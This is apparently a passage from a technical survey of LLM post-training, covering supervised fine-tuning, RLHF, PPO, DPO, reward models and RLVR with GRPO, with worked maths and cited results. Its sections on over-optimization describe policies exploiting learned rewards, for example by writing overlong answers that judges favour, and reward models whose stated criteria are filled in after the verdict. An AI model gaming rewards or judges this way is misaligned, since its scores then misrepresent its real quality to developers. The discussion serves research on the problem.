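*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) extends the argument to reasoning. A model matched OpenAI's o1-preview after SFT on 1,000 examples, which are far too few to teach mathematics from scratch, so most of the ability must have come from earlier training. The paper also asserts that no amount of post-training can draw out an ability that pretraining didn't supply, but this doesn't follow, because an experiment with so little SFT can't show what much more of it would do.

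Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turned the hypothesis into something measurable. They define the complexity of a task T, given a model with weights θ, as the length of the shortest program P that uses the model to reach a score of δ:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score(P_θ) ≥ δ }

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or a few extra weights, all compressed. No one can compute its minimum length, but any program that works gives an upper limit. The pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics test. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. That seems too little information to teach arithmetic, so the base model must have been failing mostly because it didn't answer in the right way.

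The same study also contains some evidence for the other side. The best score Vergara-Browne and colleagues could get from the pretrained SmolLM3 was 58.4%, while the post-trained version scored 82.8%. Part of that gap may exist because SmolLM3's post-training included GSM8K's training questions, and the gap reflects all of post-training rather than SFT alone.

Another objection comes from Raghavendra and colleagues, who found in 2024 that style stops improving after about 100 examples, while reasoning keeps improving with more data (summarized in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, 2026). Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that their own definition allows for this, since a higher target score may need a longer program. This is fair, but it reduces the hypothesis to the much weaker claim that a little information can improve a model a lot, which is compatible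 with SFT adding ability after that.

Ettinger and colleagues ran ablations that show both effects. They trained an earlier Olmo model on 100,000 reasoning examples, then repeated the training with up to 100,000 examples of another kind added. With the reasoning examples alone, the model scored 74.6 on MATH, the competition problems. Adding chat, multilingual, safety or precise-instruction data gave scores between 74.0 and 74.5, while adding SYNTHETIC-2, a set of verified reasoning problems, gave 82.0. Since extra training on the other data didn't raise the score, this suggests that the model learned something about mathematics from the new problems. Precise-instruction data did raise the score on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, from 52.4 to 64.1. Such data contains little academic knowledge, so the model probably just became better at giving its answer in the form the test requires.

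These results may not hold for other models. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 SFT models for *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments...* and found that some links between training data and test scores held for every base model, while others varied a lot from one model to another.

SFT seems a poor way to teach a model new facts. If an example answer states something the base model doesn't know, the loss still rewards the model for stating it, and the model can pick up a general habit of confident guessing. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler et al., 2026) tested this by rewriting example answers to keep only claims the base model could consistently recall. Models trained on the rewritten answers made up fewer facts and largely kept their general abilities.

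Chang and colleagues take the side of ability, calling SFT "a capability-building stage, not a warm-up" that sets the floor for later stages. Their evidence is a comparison with GLM-4.5-Air, which its developer post-trained from the same base model using both SFT and reinforcement learning:

| Benchmark | Rufus-Air after SFT only | GLM-4.5-Air release |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 88.3 | 83.0 |
| IFBench | 57.8 | 33.6 |
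| AIME 2025 | 90.8 | 84.2 |
| AIME 2026 | 90.0 | 86.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 68.2 | 73.9 |

This is impressive for SFT alone, and the later stages added nothing on AIME. But the team didn't run an ablation that starts the later stages from a weaker SFT checkpoint, which a claim about floors needs. It also doesn't report the base model's scores, so readers can't tell how much SFT added. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their conclusions come from experience.

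*Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* comes closer to the missing test, and its results suggest the opposite. In systematic runs on a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model, reinforcement learning improved reasoning even after SFT that taught only the structure of an answer. Whether this holds for a model 100 times larger is unknown.

SFT is not inherently limited to teaching format, although Siri's results at first appear to support the format view. SFT raised the small Llama model's IFEval score from about 15% to 46%, but its GSM8K score only from 34% to 36%. The GSM8K score had already risen from 2% to 34% during mid-training. But mid-training uses the same loss as SFT, and Siri's mid-training data included worked reasoning. The effect of SFT therefore depends on how much data the developer uses, what the data contains, and what the model has already learned.

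"Format" can also be a broad term, since it could include writing out long reasoning, which can greatly affect scores. Ai2 made two 32-billion-parameter models from the same Olmo 3 base, one to reason at length and one to answer directly. After SFT, the reasoning model scored 73.5% on AIME 2024 and the direct-answer model scored 12.7%, a difference of about 61 points.

### The shortage of public data

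Far less public data exists for post-training than for pretraining. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) lists 152 open datasets that the Marin project uses for its base models. These datasets contain 25.25 trillion tokens, over 560 times as many as Rufus-Air's SFT data.

Hall (2026), in *There is no posttraining data commons*, attributes the difference to the data each phase needs. Pretraining needs documents, which people had spent decades putting online for their own reasons. Post-training needs tasks that a model can attempt repeatedly, and hardly anyone records their work in that form. Each task requires a starting situation, a goal and tools, and reinforcement learning also requires a way to grade the result.

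Programmers come closest, because they save old versions of their code, describe the problems they are fixing and write automatic tests, but most of their work is still unusable. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, started with about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 Python projects. Only 11,407 had been accepted, were linked to a description of the problem and came with a changed test. Removing those that wouldn't run left 2,294, or about 2.5% of the original set. OpenAI later hired 93 programmers to review 1,699 of these tasks, and they flagged more than two thirds for problems such as vague instructions or unfair tests. OpenAI kept 500, and a later audit found that about a sixth of those were broken too.

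The shortage affects SFT less than reinforcement learning, because a strong model can write any number of new answers to old questions. The shortage matters most for agents. Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes that developers also use reinforcement learning environments to produce SFT data, by keeping the attempts that succeed. A model can't make real attempts without a working environment. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports that some newer companies buy closed datasets from brokers. That option doesn't suit Marin, which develops its models in public and couldn't show outsiders the data it had bought.

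## Learning from preferences: reward models, RLHF and DPO

Supervised fine-tuning needs a good answer for the model to copy. Preference training learns from judgements about which of two answers is better, which most people can make even when there is no single right answer, as with a wedding toast. Its data consists of preference pairs, each with a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The rejected answer gives the model an example of what to avoid, which supervised fine-tuning lacks. Lambert points out that preference training also works on whole answers, whereas supervised fine-tuning corrects one token at a time.

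### Who labels the pairs

At first, people judged which answers were better. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and even a ranking of four answers yields six pairwise comparisons.

Open developers now mostly use models to create preference data. For Tülu 3, Ai2 had several strong models answer 271,000 prompts and GPT-4o score the answers. For each prompt, the highest-scoring answer became the chosen response, and a lower-scoring answer became the rejected one. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, put the cost of GPT-4o's scoring at about $10,000.

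For mathematics problems, a program can label the answers. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a model attempt each problem several times, then paired a random correct answer with a random incorrect one. A problem produced no pair if the attempts were all correct or all incorrect. A developer can also skip labelling and assume that a large model's answer is better than a small model's, as Ai2 did for much of Olmo 3's preference data.

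A preference label records which answer was preferred but not why. If the preferred answers in a dataset also tend to be longer, a model can learn to write longer answers. Preference pairs can also teach a model to comply with harmful requests.

### Turning comparisons into scores

The usual way to get from comparisons to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assigns each answer a number r, the reward, and assumes that

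P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If A has a reward of 1.5 and B has 0.5, the difference is 1 and people should prefer A about 73% of the time. With equal rewards the probability is 50%, and with a difference of 3 it is 95%.

A reward model is a language model that developers have altered to output one such number for a prompt and answer. Training reduces this loss on each pair:

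L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

With rewards of 1.5 for the chosen answer and 0.5 for the rejected one, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the rewards were swapped, the loss would be 1.31.

A reward model's training loss depends only on the difference between the rewards for the chosen and rejected answers, so rewards of 101.5 and 100.5 give the same loss as 1.5 and 0.5, and a reward of zero has no particular meaning. This makes it risky to compare rewards across prompts. Chang and colleagues ran one reward model over several public datasets while developing Rufus-Air. Chosen answers in HH-RLHF, a dataset of short conversations, averaged −4.23, while rejected answers in Arena Human Preference averaged +12.08. This doesn't show that the rejected Arena answers were better, since the two datasets have different prompts.

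### Reward models, judge models and verifiers

Developers also get scores from judge models and verifiers, which work differently:

| | What it is | How it scores an answer | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | A network trained on preference pairs | Outputs a number | Open-ended requests |
| Judge model | A language model with grading instructions | Writes a grade or picks a winner | Open-ended requests, or comparison with a reference answer |
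| Verifier | A program | Runs tests or compares the result with a known one | Mathematics, code, precise instructions |

A verifier can have bugs, but it has no taste in writing style that a model could learn to flatter.

Reward models and judge models have become harder to tell apart. Developers train a generative reward model on preference pairs, and it writes out criteria and compares the answers on each before giving a verdict. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model writes the criteria and another applies them. The team trains the two models in turns, rewarding both when the verdict matches the label.

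Written reasons make a reward model's verdict easier to inspect, but they may not be what produced it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, trained a generative reward model by rewarding only its final verdict. Its verdicts improved from 72.8% to 74.9% correct, while its judgements on individual criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. A model can pick the winner from a superficial cue and then fill in the criteria to match. Adding a separate model that sees one criterion at a time and checks the judgement on it brought accuracy to 76.2% for verdicts and 63.4% for criteria. Also using reference criteria to guide the training brought these to 76.7% and 65.8%.

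### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

InstructGPT set the pattern for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The RLHF Book, the online edition of Lambert's textbook, describes the three steps InstructGPT used. OpenAI first fine-tuned a base model on good answers so it would respond to requests. It then trained a reward model on people's comparisons of answers. Finally, the fine-tuned model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the model being trained in this last step the policy, and each answer it writes a rollout.

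The reward model can score as many new answers as the policy writes, which no group of labellers could do. But it is only an approximation of what people want, and the policy may find answers that it overrates. The training objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

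Here π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model, and E is the average over answers y that the policy generates for prompts x. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the same answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A with a reward of 1.5 and B with 0.5. The reference model writes A 20% of the time, and β is 1:

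| Policy | Chance of A | Average reward | KL divergence | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as reference | 20% | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Best compromise | 40% | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| Always A | 100% | 1.50 | 1.61 | −0.11 |

Always writing A earns the most reward but has the worst objective value. If β were 0.5, the best policy would write A 65% of the time.

OpenAI optimized this objective with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm from 2017. PPO first works out each token's advantage, A, which measures how much better things turned out than expected. A separate network, the value model, supplies the expectation. (Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, replaces it with the average reward of several answers to the same prompt.) PPO then adjusts the policy to raise

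min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where ρ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε.

With ε = 0.2 and a token whose advantage is +1, raising the token's probability by 10% raises the expression from 1 to 1.1, and raising it by 20% gives 1.2. Beyond that the expression stays at 1.2, so raising the probability further gains nothing. For a token with an advantage of −1, lowering the probability by more than 20% likewise gains nothing. The minimum matters when an update has moved a probability in the wrong direction. If the probability of the token with the +1 advantage has halved, the expression takes the unclipped value of 0.5, so training can still raise the probability again.

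Clipping lets developers make several updates from one batch of rollouts, which take a lot of compute to generate. It is easy to confuse with the KL penalty because both restrict how much the policy changes. Clipping limits how far the policy moves from the version that generated the current batch. Over hundreds of batches, the policy could still move very far from the reference model, and the KL penalty discourages that.

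### Direct preference optimization

PPO involves four large networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the same objective but needs only the first two networks and no rollouts.

For a single prompt, define a policy π* that multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward:

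π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of this policy:

r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Substituting this into the RLHF objective turns it into

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when the KL divergence is zero, so the best policy is π*. In the example with two answers and β = 1, A gets 0.2 × e^1.5 = 0.896 and B gets 0.8 × e^0.5 = 1.319. Z is their sum, 2.215, and A's probability is 0.896 / 2.215, the 40% in the table.

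With real answers, nobody can compute Z, because it sums over every text the model could write. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) explains how DPO gets around this. Z is the same for two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other:

r(y_c) − r(y_r) = β log(π*(y_c) / π_ref(y_c)) − β log(π*(y_r) / π_ref(y_r))

The Bradley–Terry model needs only this difference. Putting it into the reward-model loss, with the policy in training in place of π*, gives the DPO loss:

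L = −log σ(β log(π(y_c) / π_ref(y_c)) − β log(π(y_r) / π_ref(y_r)))

DPO thus trains the policy as if it were a reward model, with β times the log-ratio as the reward.

At the start of DPO training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios for a preference pair are 0 and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.693. If the chosen answer later has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected answer has one of −3, the chosen answer is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model, and the rejected answer is about a twentieth as likely. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, and the loss falls to −ln σ(0.5) ≈ −ln 0.622 ≈ 0.474. The pair now has less influence on the parameters, because its gradient is scaled by 1 − σ(margin), which has fallen from 0.5 to 0.378.

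Log-ratios of −1 and −6 would give the same loss, even though the chosen answer would be less likely than before training. The lost probability would go to answers outside the pair, and the loss doesn't measure how good those answers are. Lanchantin and colleagues similarly point out that a lower DPO loss doesn't guarantee a higher expected reward.

### Fixed pairs or fresh answers

Many 2026 recipes have dropped DPO in favour of online reinforcement learning, in which the policy keeps generating new answers for scoring. The argument for switching is that online training corrects the answers the policy currently gives, so it should produce a better model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the pairs in a DPO dataset usually come from another model or an older checkpoint. As training proceeds, the policy's own answers look less and less like those pairs. DPO then trains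 the policy on mistakes it no longer makes and misses new ones.

The first premise is hard to dispute. The next step, that feedback on other models' answers is much less useful, needs evidence, and Lanchantin and colleagues ran the most direct test. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on ordinary user requests with one reward model throughout, and varied the algorithm and how often the answers came from an updated policy. These are the win rates on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers to general requests:

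| Training | Answers come from | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.3 |
| DPO | the starting model | 53.2 |
| DPO | a copy updated every 10 steps | 81.6 |
| DPO | the current policy | 83.1 |
| GRPO | the current policy | 75.2 |

Training on answers the model had just generated improved results greatly, but with those answers the DPO loss worked at least as well as GRPO. A developer can therefore switch from a fixed dataset to online training and keep DPO. Online DPO generates several answers to each prompt, pairs the best with the worst according to a reward model, applies the DPO loss and repeats.

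The answers don't have to come from the very latest version of the model either. On mathematics, where a program labelled the pairs, the starting model solved 47.4% of MATH-500, a subset of MATH, and ordinary DPO raised this to 53.7%. When the copy of the model that wrote the answers was updated every 100 steps, DPO reached 58.9%, about as good as the fully online methods. The gap between ordinary DPO and the online methods is also much smaller on MATH-500 than on AlpacaEval, where both the training reward and the benchmark depend on a model's rating of the writing.

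In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found less benefit from online training. They trained Tülu 3's supervised checkpoint with PPO, using 17 different reward models. The starting checkpoint averaged 54.1 over nine benchmarks, and the DPO version of Tülu 3 averaged 60.3. The best PPO run beat DPO, but most runs with a decent reward model ended at about the same level, even though they reported each run's best intermediate checkpoint.

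*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) acknowledges several papers that favour online training but argues that offline methods still deserve study. Online training can also be expensive. For agents that search the web, every rollout can involve many steps and paid services, so *OffSeeker* (2026) trains its research agent offline. Its supervised checkpoint attempts each task several times, and a strong judge model scores the attempts. Pairing each of the two best with each of the two worst gives four pairs per task, or about 21,000 in all. Although training is offline, the pairs come from the same model that DPO then trains.

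Olmo 3 uses DPO between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Ettinger and colleagues tested this order on the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The supervised checkpoint averaged 70.1. DPO alone raised this to 72.7, reinforcement learning alone to 71.9, and DPO followed by reinforcement learning to 74.1. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller gaps may be noise.

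The Rufus-Air team chose RLHF with GRPO over DPO so that the reward would score the policy's own answers, but it reports no DPO run for comparison. Its reward model came from the public Skywork series. The team put RLHF last of eight stages because it considered a learned reward the easiest to exploit and wanted to limit the time spent optimizing it.

### Delta learning

Olmo 3's use of DPO rests on the delta learning hypothesis: what matters most in a pair is the contrast between the answers, and the chosen answer can be mediocre. Geng and colleagues first tested this on something easy to count. They took Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer, and trained it on answers with only two or three:

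| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| Supervised, on answers with 3 | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

Supervised fine-tuning made the model's output more like the examples, whereas DPO trained it to use more headings. It came to use far more than any response in the data, until nearly every word was a heading.

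The effect on general quality was much smaller. Training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. Supervised training on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and training on the reversed preference pairs lowered it to 63.2. A 0.4-point gain is weak evidence by itself, but the drop with reversed pairs suggests that the direction of the preference matters.

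Geng and colleagues replaced Tülu 3's preference data without using a judge model, and generating the answers took about 6% of the original compute. They kept the prompts and the starting checkpoint but took every chosen answer from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and every rejected answer from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The resulting model matched Tülu 3 on a suite of 11 benchmarks.

They also proved, for logistic regression (a much simpler kind of model), that the difference between two teachers can be a useful training signal even when each teacher is misleading on its own. The chosen answers should not be significantly worse than what the model being trained already writes. Above that threshold, the gap in quality between the chosen and rejected answers matters most.

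Ettinger and colleagues built preference pairs for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 by using answers from Qwen3 32B as the chosen ones and answers from Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected ones. The final dataset had 200,000 prompts. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter checkpoint, more supervised training on the chosen answers lowered the average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. DPO also raised the AIME 2025 score from 58.8 to 66.3, but lowered the IFEval score from 79.7 to 75.2.

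Qwen3 32B averages 83.2 on the same benchmarks, far above the model in training, so this isn't a test of weak chosen answers. Surprisingly, copying the stronger model made the checkpoint worse. The team conjectures that the checkpoint had already learned from better examples.

The clearest evidence for contrast comes from Olmo 3 Instruct. The team tried to improve Ai2's older preference data by using stronger models to write the answers and GPT-4.1 to judge them, and got nothing for it:

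| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (supervised checkpoint) | 51.9 |
| Older Olmo 2 data | 55.5 |
| Stronger writers and judge | 55.4 |
| The same, with some weak writers added | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst answer always rejected | 57.4 |
| Large model's answer over small model's | 57.6 |
| Both of the last two combined | 60.4 |

The stronger writers had probably made both answers in each pair good, so there was little difference to learn from. Making the rejected answers worse fixed this.

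### Over-optimization

The model that turned every word into a heading had behaved exactly as its data trained it to. The main hazard of preference training is over-optimization, which means continuing to raise a learned reward after real quality has stopped improving.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people rate every checkpoint would have cost too much, so they let a large reward model stand in for human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimized policies against the smaller ones, and tracked both scores. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and then fell. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the large model's score with the curve

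R = d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model

With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, quality rises to 1.45 at a KL divergence of 4, peaks at 1.79 when the divergence is about 20, and drops to 0.79 by a divergence of 100. Larger reward models and more data to train them led to better results.

They also found that the KL penalty did not improve quality at a given distance from the starting model. It acted much like stopping training earlier, though they warned that this might depend on their settings. The experiment used a reward model in place of human judges, so it can't show how people's opinions would have changed.

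DPO has no separate reward model, but training on more preference pairs can still make a model worse. In Ettinger and colleagues' experiments, scores on AlpacaEval and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, stopped improving after about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then began to drop, while AIME 2024 scores were still rising. No single dataset size was best for every benchmark, so the team tuned it as they would the learning rate.

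Chang and colleagues had a related problem choosing prompts for Rufus-Air's RLHF stage. Unfiltered HH-RLHF prompts hurt coding and instruction following. HelpSteer3 is more varied, but the reward model couldn't score some of its prompts consistently, and scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse while the reward slowly rose. Agent tasks and prompts with complicated constraints were unsuitable for the same reason. The team chose 75,815 filtered HH-RLHF prompts. These were simpler, but the reward model could score them consistently.

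The most familiar symptom of over-optimization is long answers. In Arena Human Preference, the chosen answers average 1,055 tokens and the rejected ones 624. Judge models tend to favour longer answers, and large models write more than small ones, so the chosen answers in Olmo 3's pairs also tended to be longer. In a fifth of the pairs with one answer from a large model and one from a small model, the chosen answer was at least 564 tokens longer. Other training stages can lengthen answers too. Rufus-Air's answers had already grown longer during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with other rewards, without becoming correspondingly more useful.

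For Olmo 3 Instruct, Ettinger and colleagues kept only chat preference pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. After DPO, the model scored lower on mathematics, where longer answers help, but the team almost always preferred its answers when reading them. After reinforcement learning, it also scored higher than the version trained without the filter. The team suspects that shorter answers made better use of the 8,000-token limit during that stage.

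Chang and colleagues instead reduced the reward of overlong answers during training. They also tracked the reward on prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult open-ended requests, and released the checkpoint from step 29. Rufus-Air's win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on Arena-Hard's hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing, where the official GLM-4.5-Air still scores higher, at 60.3%. The other benchmarks they monitored moved by no more than 1.3 points, so the stage seems to have done little damage elsewhere. The gains are less certain evidence of quality, because Arena-Hard relies on a judge model and the team watched its prompts throughout the run.

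### Choosing a reward model

A better reward model should delay over-optimization, so developers want to know which one is best before they use compute on training. RewardBench 2, a benchmark by Malik and colleagues, has 1,865 prompts, most of them real user requests that no earlier benchmark had used. In five of its six domains, each prompt comes with one good answer and three bad ones, and the reward model has to score the good one highest, which random guessing would do 25% of the time.

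The sixth domain has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every rainbow colour above every wrong answer, without scoring red much higher than green. If it did score red much higher, training would teach the policy to say red every time.

The best reward model Malik and colleagues list averages 84.1%, but scores only 66.3% on precise instructions. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the reward model used for Rufus-Air, averages 78.4% and scores 50.0% on precise instructions. That is consistent with the trouble Chang and colleagues had with complicated constraints, which they might have anticipated by checking the scores for each domain.

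RewardBench 2 scores predict well how a reward model will perform in best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one, with no further training. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each question in seven other benchmarks. The correlation between the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores and the accuracy of their choices was 0.87.

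The scores predict PPO results much less well. Very low scores did predict poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models didn't help at all because they came from a different line of models than the policy, such as a reward model built on Llama Instruct and used to train Tülu. Results also dropped when the reward model was trained on different kinds of prompts than those used in PPO. An earlier paper, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found that higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results after RLHF among the top reward models.

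Best-of-N sampling resembles the benchmark because in both, the reward model chooses from a fixed set of answers. In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps changing in response to the scores and can move towards answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's recipe to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model. Rufus-Air is a partial counterexample, because its Arena-Hard scores rose even though its reward model was derived from Qwen and its policy from GLM.

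## Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

A developer doesn't need a reward model for tasks whose answers a program can check. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the policy writes an answer, a program called a verifier checks it, and training raises the probability of answers that pass. Ai2 named the method in its Tülu 3 report of November 2024.

### Verifiers

The simplest verifier compares the model's answer with the known correct answer. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the usual setup for mathematics, in which the model writes its reasoning and then puts its final answer in a box. The model gets a reward of 1 if that answer matches the known one, and 0 otherwise.

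For code, the verifier runs the model's program against a set of tests. The developer can reward the model only when every test passes, or in proportion to the share of tests that pass.

A short function can verify whether a response follows precise instructions. If the prompt asks for three paragraphs without commas, the function counts the paragraphs and searches for commas. Olmo 3's training prompts combine up to five such constraints, according to *OlmoRL / GRPO*, a digest of the technical report. Other verifiable tasks include formal proofs, which a proof checker can validate, and tasks that a simulator can score (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

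None of these verifiers checks the reasoning, so RLVR needs final answers or tests but no worked solutions, and the policy can find methods that nobody demonstrated. However, a careful solution with a mistake in the last line gets a reward of 0, and a lucky guess gets 1.

Errors in extracting answers do more harm in training than in a benchmark, where they only distort the score. When a correct answer is rejected during training, the model becomes less likely to write it again.

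### One step of GRPO

Most developers run RLVR with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. GRPO omits PPO's value model, which is usually about as large as the policy. Ai2 switched from PPO to GRPO for Tülu 3.1 8B in February 2025, and Ai2's *Welcome to Open Instruct* reports that the new model beat the old one on almost all of its evaluations.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, walks through one step. The software picks a batch of problems, and the policy writes a group of answers to each one, often eight or sixteen. The software records the probability of every token as the policy writes it. The verifier then scores the answers, and each answer gets an advantage:

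A = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two of eight answers are correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

Finally, training raises the probability of every token in the correct answers and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones, using PPO's clipped objective to limit each change. Generating the answers takes most of the time, and Verma's runs, like many others, use separate software built for fast generation. The trainer has to copy the updated parameters to that software after each step. If the copy fails, the software keeps generating answers with an outdated policy, and the loss doesn't show the failure.

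Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. A wrong answer may contain nine good steps and one bad one, and all ten become less likely. This makes RLVR a slow way to learn from any single answer. But over many groups, the good steps also appear in correct answers and the bad step rarely does, so the correct answers partly offset the penalty on the good steps.

The size of the advantages depends on how many answers in the group are correct:

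| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

When all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so each reward minus the mean is 0. (The software adds a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The policy learns nothing from such a group, although the developer has used compute to generate eight answers.

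This can make a healthy run look broken. Verma trained a 32-billion-parameter model on hard competition mathematics, and 70% of the steps showed zero reward and zero loss. Verma had decided to stop the run before realizing the model was learning steadily from the other steps. An earlier run really was stuck, with a reward of exactly 0 for 156 steps. For a stuck run, Verma recommends doing some supervised fine-tuning first or giving partial credit for answers that come close.

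### Choosing problems of the right difficulty

If the policy solves a problem with probability p, a group of eight answers includes both correct and incorrect ones with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. This probability is 99% when p is 0.5, 57% when p is 0.1 or 0.9, and 8% when p is 0.01 or 0.99. Developers therefore filter their problems by difficulty before training.

For Olmo 3, Ai2 had the starting checkpoint answer each prompt eight times and dropped prompts that it answered correctly six or more times (a pass rate above 62.5%). A prompt at that limit would still produce a group with both correct and incorrect answers 98% of the time. But the model improves during training, and prompts near the limit soon become too easy. The filter is also rough, since a prompt with a true success rate of 50% gets six or more correct answers 14% of the time.

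*OlmoRL / GRPO* describes the filter as removing only easy problems, which will rarely become hard again. The filter keeps problems that the starting checkpoint never solves in eight attempts, since they may become solvable later.

### What the variants of GRPO repair

The original GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 therefore gets −0.0058 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only −0.00058 if it has 1,000. Because longer wrong answers get a smaller penalty per token, wrong answers tend to grow longer. Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant whose name stands for "GRPO done right", removes this division. It also removes the division by the standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to problems the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

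DAPO, which ByteDance published in 2025, changes the clipping and the sampling. With the usual clipping limit of 20%, training gains nothing from raising a token's probability from 0.01 to more than 0.012 in one batch, while a token at 0.9 could go all the way to 1. The limit therefore mostly restricts unlikely tokens, and the policy can settle on one way of answering too early. DAPO raises the upper limit and leaves the lower one unchanged. It also discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of groups with both. This filters problems by difficulty and adjusts as the model changes. Verma notes that DAPO beat DeepSeek's R1-Zero on AIME with half the training steps, while a plain GRPO baseline scored far lower.

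GSPO, from Alibaba's Qwen team, addresses instability in mixture-of-experts models, where a small network called a router sends each token through only a few of many subnetworks, the experts. A small update can change which experts handle a token, so the token's probability may jump even if the policy has barely changed overall. These jumps disrupt GRPO's clipping, which works token by token. GSPO instead computes one ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of its tokens' probability ratios. If one token in a hundred becomes three times as likely and the others stay the same, the ratio is 3^(1/100), or about 1.01. According to Verma, this stopped the collapses that token-level ratios caused in such models.

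### From DeepSeek-R1 to Olmicro

DeepSeek's release of R1 and R1-Zero in January 2025 was the turning point for open models. Reinforcement learning alone raised R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 71.0%. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) describes the reward system, which rewarded only a correct final answer and the required format. The model still learned to check its work and reconsider its approach. RLVR has since become a standard part of training reasoning models.

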